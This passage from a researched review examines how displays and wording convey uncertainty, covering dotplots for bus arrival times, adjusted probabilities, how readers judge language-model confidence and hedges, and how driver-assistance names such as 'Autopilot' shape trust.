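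Kay and colleagues tested how well 541 people, nearly all users of a bus app, could read probabilities from such pictures. Estimates from a density plot varied about 1.15 times as much as estimates from 20 dots, which made the 20-dot estimates 1 to 3 percentage points more precise. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared, perhaps because people stopped counting and judged the area, as with a density plot. Participants were also more confident with 20 dots, and their more confident answers in that condition tended to be slightly more accurate.

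Fernandes and colleagues then had 408 people each decide 40 times when to go to the bus stop, using one of ten displays. Participants earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for waiting, and the coins became a cash bonus. After each choice, they found out when the bus had come. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff as a share of the best possible one.

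By the last trial, people with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their decisions also varied less. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute worked nearly as well, although such curves have a reputation for being hard to read. How well text displays worked depended on which probability they gave. Those that gave a 60% or 99% chance did almost as well as 20-dot plots, but the one that gave an 85% chance was little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues see no reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. This is the weakness of text, because a designer can't know in advance which probability each passenger needs.

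The dots' 5-point gain was more than half of the possible improvement, because people who saw only a single time already earned about 92% of the maximum. But participants learned from immediate feedback, which many operators never get. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) makes this point about air pollution, whose effects are often hidden and slow to appear. Dotplots also need explaining. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with them and found them fuzzier than density plots. In a second pilot, people who were given an explanation rated them as more concrete.

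People can read a picture accurately and still make a poor decision. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared dotplots, density plots, intervals and animated outcomes in a fantasy sports game. Participants estimated how much a new player would help their team and decided whether to pay for the player. Dotplots did relatively well on both tasks, while the ranking of intervals and density plots depended on the task. Designers should therefore test a display with the decision it is meant to support.

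These results apply most directly to predictions of a quantity, such as an arrival time or the remaining range of an electric car. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer is a single probability, so 16 filled dots out of 20 give no more information than "80%". The dots may still make the probability easier to grasp. Kay and colleagues cite a review which found that grids of small figures, each representing a patient, helped people judge medical risks more accurately.

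### Changing the number to suit the reader

Nizri and colleagues took a different approach with the exaggerated probabilities mentioned earlier. They kept the number but changed its value to allow for the way people respond to it. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. If *p* is the stated probability, the weight it receives is

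*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strong the distortion is, and at γ = 1 there is none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, and ran each probability through an approximate inverse of the formula before displaying it. The table shows the results of both formulas.

| True probability | Weight it gets if shown unchanged | Number shown after the adjustment |
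|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

The approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average but is least accurate at high percentages. An exact inverse would turn 90% into about 97%. From about 91% upwards, the published formula gives slightly more than 100%. A screen would presumably have to cap this at 100%, so a system with a 9% chance of being wrong would appear certain.

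The experiments compared five versions of the predictions: the model's raw probabilities, recalibrated ones, adjusted versions of both, and a control in which the outcomes were random. Each participant saw one version, with 30 people per version for the rain forecasts and 35 for the loans. In each of 20 cases, participants rated how likely they were to cancel the outing or approve the loan, saw the outcome, recalled the prediction and the outcome, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

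The researchers measured the effect on decisions as the correlation between each person's ratings and the predictions. This correlation was highest when the probabilities were both recalibrated and adjusted. It was significantly higher than with every other version, except the adjusted raw probabilities in the loan task. Reported trust was lowest for the random control but did not differ significantly among the other four versions. Trust also did not change significantly between the first case and the last.

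The higher correlation does not show that people decided better. The adjustment leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged but spreads the numbers out towards 0 and 100%, which can raise the correlation even if people respond to the numbers as before. The random control doesn't rule this out, because people had good reason to stop following forecasts that kept failing. The loan task offered a more direct test, since participants earned up to 10 cents for each good decision and lost up to 10 cents for each bad one. But the paper gives only the average bonus across all versions, $0.31 out of a possible $2.

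### Is an adjusted number still honest?

If it rains on only 80% of the days when a display shows "94%", the number is miscalibrated, and someone who calculates with it can make a worse decision. Suppose a couple can hire a tent for $600 to avoid a $10,000 loss if it rains on their wedding. The tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 6%. If the true chance is 10% but the display shows 4.5%, a couple who do the sum will decide against the tent.

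Nizri and colleagues justify the adjustment by arguing that people act on the probability they perceive. On this view, a display is accurate if it leaves people with the right impression, so a plain "80%" that people treat as 68% is inaccurate. The adjusted figure may work better for a couple who go by feel, because the formula gives 4.5% a weight of about 10%. But the same screen has to serve both couples, and the designer can't tell which one is looking at it.

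The argument also depends on people misjudging the probability. Prospect theory describes how much weight people give a probability when they make a choice, which can differ from how likely they believe the outcome is. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) mentions this distinction. A patient may understand a 10% risk of paralysis and still give it extra weight because the outcome frightens them. Showing that patient 4.5% instead would override a preference without correcting any mistake.

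None of this research tested what happens when users find out that the numbers are exaggerated. Participants in the rain experiment saw the outcomes, but 20 forecasts are too few to reveal much. If five of them read "94%" and the true chance of rain was 80%, about one of those days would be dry, which a participant could easily put down to bad luck. Over a longer period people might well notice, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Someone who has learned that "94%" means 80% may then underweight the 80% as before, which would cancel the benefit. If the designer responds by exaggerating more, the displayed numbers will soon be too close to 100% to raise further. Users who feel deceived may also start to doubt unadjusted numbers.

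Nizri and colleagues plan to study fitting γ to particular domains. This could correct the bias more precisely, but the same true probability would appear as different numbers in different systems, so users could no longer compare numbers across systems. Auditors would also need a record of the original figure to check whether the system was calibrated.

Designers can try to improve decisions without changing the probability they show, for example by recommending an action separately so that users can tell the estimate from the advice. The advice alone may not be enough. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads against ice on a limited budget. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best action. Kay and colleagues' explanation is that the best policy sometimes means salting roads that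 never freeze, and after a few such nights people who don't know the odds stop following the advice.

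## How do people read confidence in a language model's text?

A chatbot's answer usually comes without a number, colour or picture to show how reliable it is, so readers have to judge that from the text. The text is a poor guide because language models write fluently whether or not the answer is well supported. A person who doesn't know the dose of a drug will often hesitate or stay vague, but a model can give a wrong dose in the same tone and with as much detail as the right one.

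In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were plainly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day and placing it in direct sunlight, when the plant needs little water and indirect light. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and of wrong answers at 3.63.

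### Three sources of a confidence signal

To show doubt in the right places, a system first needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. There are three common ways to get this estimate from a language model.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each candidate. For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and scale them to add up to 100%. This is harder in free text, because the probability is divided among many ways of saying the same thing. One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

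A second way to estimate a model's confidence is to measure how often its answers agree. Software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If eight answers out of ten name Canberra and two name Sydney, agreement is 80%. This method works without access to token probabilities, but ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one. It can also fail when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

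The third way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability. This probability can differ a lot from how sure the model's ordinary answer sounds.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle to compare the first and third signals. A person described a piece, and the model had to find it among 24 similar pieces. The table shows calibration error (lower is better) and AUC (higher is better) for 554 moves by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which chose the right piece 53% of the time.

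| Signal | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The raw token probabilities were far too high. The researchers corrected most of this by dividing the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, but they needed moves with known answers to find the constant. The stated confidence was about right without any correction. According to the paper's abstract, it also separates right moves from wrong ones better than the raw probabilities do, but the difference is tiny and not statistically significant. The AUC was 0.65, which means a right move had higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three.

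Newer models did not do clearly better. Poelitz and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to spread their confidence over all the pieces, and used how widely they spread it as a measure of doubt. Across the three models, this measure separated right from wrong moves with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.66.

The models' confidence also failed to reflect errors caused by look-alike pieces. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models made more errors and became less confident, as they should. When they instead put more look-alike pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% but confidence barely fell. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike, when they should have divided it among the candidates. A display based on the models' confidence would give no warning of these errors.

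The models also expressed little of their uncertainty to their partners. When the person asked for a piece, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. All three used general hedges less than 1% of the time.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's text conveys its confidence to readers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models explained each answer. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged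 40 answers.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
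| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers of ordinary text | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of ordinary text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary text, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities were useful for telling them apart. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were much more accurate than they were. These models are several generations old, and the same level of trust would be less excessive with a more accurate model. But higher accuracy alone wouldn't help readers spot the remaining wrong answers.

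Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed part of both gaps. The benefit is probably smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the best ones and 0.59 for ordinary text. Nobody in the study used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether readers would learn to use such wording better over time.

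Longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions with only an answer and a statement of confidence had about 9. Readers trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no meaningful difference. Adding detail to make an answer more helpful may therefore also make its errors more convincing.

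Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a language model's ordinary text sounds too sure. First, developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. They did not test either explanation in this study.

Telling a model to sound unsure can lead it to argue against a correct answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When asked to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a bad argument against its answer and then named a different, wrong one. Adding a plain statement of confidence to the answer would be safer than asking the model to justify uncertainty it may not have.

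Participants judged the models better with matched wording, but their own answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise doubtful answers more often but did not know enough to correct them, like the operators described earlier who lacked complementary skill.

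### What hedges do

People react strongly to the opening words of an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after various phrases:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

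All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large to be. The task was also a simulation without real model answers. To compare how different models express confidence in words, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected sentences at five levels, from high confidence to refusing to answer, and had people annotate them.

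Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on more realistic answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and showed most participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. One group's answers had no hedges. Some of the second group's answers had first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", and some of the third group's had impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but…".

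The first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and people gave more correct answers. An analysis that was not planned in advance suggests that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant, possibly because "It's not clear" can mean that medical experts disagree, while "I'm not sure" is plainly a warning about the system.

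The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that a particular answer was wrong. Unless most of the system's answers were wrong, the hedges could help only by making people think harder or look for information elsewhere. That may work in an experiment with a handful of questions, but it gives less reason to expect a lasting benefit than hedges that marked the wrong answers would. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing no improvement in accuracy, but the original paper reports one.

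Confidence indicators beside the text had much smaller effects in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Some participants saw a label, a percentage or a sentence that signalled high or low confidence. They rated the accuracy of the high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and the low-confidence ones at 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. But when the answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell further if the indicator had signalled high confidence than if it had signalled low confidence. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn how reliable the signals were.

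Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. A label such as "right in about 85 of 100 similar answers" would rule out most of these readings, provided the developer has measured that rate.

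### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Readers also look for signs of reliability in the content of an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated explanations as a reason to rely on an answer, contradictions as a reason not to, and sources as a way to check it.

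The researchers then tested these features with 308 people who answered difficult questions with the help of an invented model called "Theta". They varied whether its answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but less so than with an explanation | Lower |

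Adding either explanations or sources made participants more confident in their own final answers. Much like long text in the earlier experiment, explanations persuaded people regardless of whether the answer was right. Sources were more selective, since people could use them to check the answer. But participants rarely clicked on the links in the earlier medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, and unopened sources can make an answer look more credible without helping people check it.

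People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This result is less certain because the contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that the interface should highlight contradictions rather than leave readers to find them.

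In the fact-checking experiment described earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by contrast, seeing an explanation made no difference to people's confidence. Those participants had a different task, judging a model's verdicts on claims, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The thesis also distinguishes three qualities that readers can easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people do their task. The explanations for Theta's answers gave reasons why an answer might be true but did not necessarily show how the model had arrived at it, so their fluency was not evidence that the model's process was sound.

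### Marking the doubtful part

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't tell readers which part to check. An interface can instead highlight particular words or lines. Warren and colleagues summarise several experiments on this:

- Do and colleagues coloured parts of an answer according to how factual they were. Readers found it easier to check the answer and trusted it more.
- In another study, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers.
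- Programmers finished faster when the software highlighted code that they were likely to have to edit, and they preferred having the highlights.

What to highlight probably matters more than the highlighting itself. A token can have a low probability simply because other tokens would work equally well, as when a variable could be called "total", "sum" or "result". A wrong formula may get a high probability because it is common in the training data. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues for the similar point that token probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty. Predicting which code a programmer will change is closer to what the programmer needs to know.

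The puzzle experiment shows that marking the right things matters a great deal. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded moves by GPT-4.1 from the perspective of its human partner, who normally couldn't see which piece the model had placed. Only 36% of these moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (percentage points) |
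|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 21 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot without making the model sound less confident. Someone who asked for a pink piece and reads that the model placed a blue one can see the error without a confidence signal.

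Well-placed hedges helped further, and people did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers had hedged only moves they knew were wrong, which no real system can do. The fourth row shows the results when hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were barely better placed than random ones. Hedging correct moves reduced people's acceptance of them from 87% to 49%.

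Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Results were worse with the hedges than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was also a hard test for hedges, because the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, on the moves in this study, compared with 0.65 on the full set. Automatic hedges might still be worthwhile with a better confidence signal. Participants only judged recordings, so the study didn't test whether they would have resolved the misunderstandings in a live conversation.

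### One answer written three ways

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about a day trip to an island. The model has good grounds for two parts of its answer but not for the time of the last boat, which may have changed for the winter. The answer could take three forms:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Unhedged | Ferries leave from the main pier, and bicycles travel free. The last boat back on Sunday is at 18:30. |
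| Hedged throughout | I think ferries leave from the main pier, and bicycles probably travel free. The last boat back on Sunday might be at 18:30, but I'm not sure about any of this. |
| Hedged on the doubtful claim | Ferries leave from the main pier, and bicycles travel free. I'm not sure about the last boat back on Sunday. It was at 18:30 in summer, so check the winter timetable. |

A traveller who reads the unhedged version will probably rely on all three claims, including the boat time. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers of ordinary text could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and people in the puzzle experiment accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Adding a paragraph about the island's history would probably also make the traveller more confident about the boat time.

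The fully hedged version will probably lower trust in all three claims without showing that the boat time should be checked first. A cautious traveller may check all three, just as random hedges seem to have made some people in the medical experiment more careful. A traveller in a hurry may leave the bicycle at home unnecessarily, or ignore the hedges and miss the boat.

The third version should work best if the model is unsure about the right claim, because the traveller then has one thing to check and knows where to check it. If the model is wrong about the bicycles, however, the hedge on the boat may make the rest of the answer look verified. The puzzle experiment gives mixed evidence. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves (62%, up from 56%). When the researchers placed the hedges, people accepted fewer (37%, down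 from 51%). Each message in that study concerned a single move, so the results may not apply exactly to an answer that hedges one claim among several.

### When every answer has a hedge

If a chatbot hedges every answer, as a company that worries about blame may prefer, readers can't use the hedges to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, if it gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and hedges them all, 10% of the hedged answers are wrong, the same as its overall error rate. If it instead hedges 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, 57% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 4% of the others. Readers then have a good reason to stop at a hedge, and they need to do so 105 times instead of 1,000.

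People would probably learn to skip constant hedges, as they learn to ignore frequent false alarms and to discount an AI that is always too confident. They might then also skip the hedge on a doubtful answer. The experiments on hedging described here were too short to test this prediction. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues judged 40 answers each, while a regular user may read thousands.

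A developer can test beforehand whether hedges carry any information by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers in a sample. If the two rates are about the same, better wording won't help, and the system needs a better signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

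## How do product names, accuracy claims and first impressions change trust?

A hedge or a confidence score applies to one answer, but people also judge a system as a whole by its name, by claims such as "95% accurate", and by how well it worked the first time they tried it. These can raise or lower their trust, but rarely help them identify which answers are wrong.

### What a general warning does to reliance

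Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its operator accepts 75 of the right outputs and 15 of the wrong ones. After reading a general warning that the system makes mistakes, the operator rejects 18 of the 90 outputs they would otherwise have accepted, choosing them no better than at random. A specific warning about the kind of case the system tends to get wrong might cause just as many extra rejections, but more of them would be of wrong outputs.

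| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 75 | 15 | 6% | 75% | 80 |
| General warning | 60 | 12 | 25% | 60% | 68 |
| Specific warning | 67 | 5 | 16% | 25% | 82 |

The general warning reduces overreliance, but the operator rejects five more right outputs for each extra error they catch. If the operator accepts a share *a* of right outputs and a share *b* of wrong ones, rejecting a random fraction *q* of the accepted outputs changes the gap between the two shares from *a* − *b* to (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*). Here the gap shrinks from about 19 percentage points to 15, so the operator has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

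Such a warning can still be worthwhile if accepting an error does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right output. This is often true in a car, where taking the wheel unnecessarily does little harm and a crash can kill. Praise for a system has the opposite effect of a warning, leading people to accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong.

### What drivers infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone about five Level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise. Each driver heard two of the five names and said which activities would be safe while using each system. The interviewers did not mention the brands or describe what the systems do.

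Teoh's employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the percentages in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's name. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". More people also thought they could safely text or read a book with "Autopilot" than with any other name. Six percent thought they could take a nap with it, compared with 3% for the other names.

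These beliefs did not match the real systems. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet people were more willing to do so with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the name, though, because many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news and may also have been judging its reputation.

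AAA, the US motoring organisation, reported in *What's In A Name?* (2018) that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The sample was 1,003 drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. The 40% could reflect a general misunderstanding of the technology rather than the names, because there are no answers about a more modest name to compare it with.

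Regular users of these systems know much more about them than their names. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* surveyed about 200 users each of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving unassisted. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise has a fairly neutral name, so what a system allows and how well it works probably influence experienced users at least as much as its name does.

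### One system under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, gave one system two names and tested the effect on a real road. Ninety drivers who had never used a Level 2 system learned about Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its logos covered. Half were introduced to it as "AutonoDrive", with material that emphasised what it could do, and half as "DriveAssist", with material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, while in the DriveAssist video she kept them in her lap near the wheel. Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false.

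Participants answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The first four rows of the table come from AAA's *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* and the rest from Singer and Jenness.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the drive** | | |
| Believed the car would act to avoid a vehicle moving into it from the side | 42% | 4% |
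| Believed it would slow down for a tight curve by itself | 56% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| **During the drive** | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to respond when the system handed back control | 23% | 6% |
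| **After the drive** | | |
| Knew the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides | 44% | 84% |

The car could not do either of the things in the first two rows. All but two of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The AutonoDrive group therefore knew they had to supervise the car but overestimated what it would do, which could make supervising it seem less urgent.

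The five-second difference in response times is less certain than it looks. Singer and Jenness had decided in advance to count responses of more than four seconds as too slow, and by that standard the two groups did not differ significantly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same title (2020) reports the difference but not this result. Super Cruise allows drivers to take both hands off the wheel, so doing that was not a mistake.

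Part of the difference in beliefs came from better calibration in the DriveAssist group. Everyone in both groups knew that the system responds to vehicles ahead, but far more of the DriveAssist group also knew that it does not respond to vehicles at the sides. But the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in all 18 driving situations that the researchers asked about, so the material probably shifted trust in general too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of the text, pictures and narrator's tone, because all of them changed together.

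Driving the car then undid some of the benefit. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Before the drive, this group had been less confident than the AutonoDrive group about all eight potential collisions in the questionnaire. Afterwards the difference was significant for only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group had barely changed. The DriveAssist group became more mistaken because the drive was mostly uneventful and gave people little chance to see the system fail.

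### The California case over Tesla's names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took Tesla to an administrative court over its marketing. According to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it filed accusations in November 2023 objecting to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to the statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

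After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. Tesla's naming, the judge wrote, "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about one name since 2014 and the other since 2016.

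The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to address its use of the term "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that it would not suspend Tesla's licences.

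Tesla still disputes the ruling. Four days before that announcement, it sued the DMV in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company called the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed". It wants to regain the right to use both terms and says nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear, repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. The suit still appeared undecided in late October 2026.

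The AAA Foundation experiment suggests that Tesla could be right about those statements and the DMV still right about the names. Participants had just received explicit information about the limits, and almost all understood their role, but the more enthusiastic presentation still left many with false beliefs about what the car could do.

A separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers has also not settled whether the names mislead people, because that dispute is about whether buyers can bring their claims together. On 16 October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers then asked all the judges of the Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such cases, according to Law360's *Tesla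 Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The case is also unlikely to show whether a new name makes drivers more careful. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026), Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature in the United States and Canada, so researchers there can't compare how people use the same product under a different name. Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving and kept it, but any comparison would have to account for changes in the software. "Supervised" at least names the driver's duty, and in Czupi and Shi's experiment, descriptive names and reminders together helped people understand their role.

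### Stated accuracy and experience

Companies often advertise a single accuracy figure measured on test data. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how much such a figure matters once people have seen the system work. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected how much participants trusted the model and how often they changed their own predictions to match it. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy.

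Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed people the model's confidence in its predictions. According to a summary by Poelitz and colleagues, this confidence influenced whether people believed an answer was right, but whether they accepted it depended more on the accuracy they had observed.

Giving more weight to experience is sensible only if there is enough of it. If a vendor claims 90% accuracy and a user sees 16 right answers out of 20, the user has little reason to doubt the claim, because a system that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. With 14 right answers, the chance falls to about 1%, and the user should then suspect that their cases are harder than the vendor's test cases. If the vendor tested 1,000 cases, adding the user's 20 would still give an estimate of almost 90%, but pooling the cases makes sense only if both sets contain the same kind of case.

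If someone trusts a 70% accurate system as though it were 95% accurate, correcting the figure brings their average trust closer to the system's actual accuracy. But unless they can recognise errors some other way, they will also reject more correct answers, like the operator who read the general warning.

### The same facts in different words

"Right in 80% of cases" and "wrong in 20% of cases" contain the same information, but people may react to them differently. In a 1988 consumer experiment, Levin and Gaeth found that people rated ground beef more favourably when its label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat". The difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. People take much longer to judge an AI system by using it than to judge beef by tasting it, so wording might influence them for longer. Rewording an accuracy claim can't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, because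 it adds no information about either.

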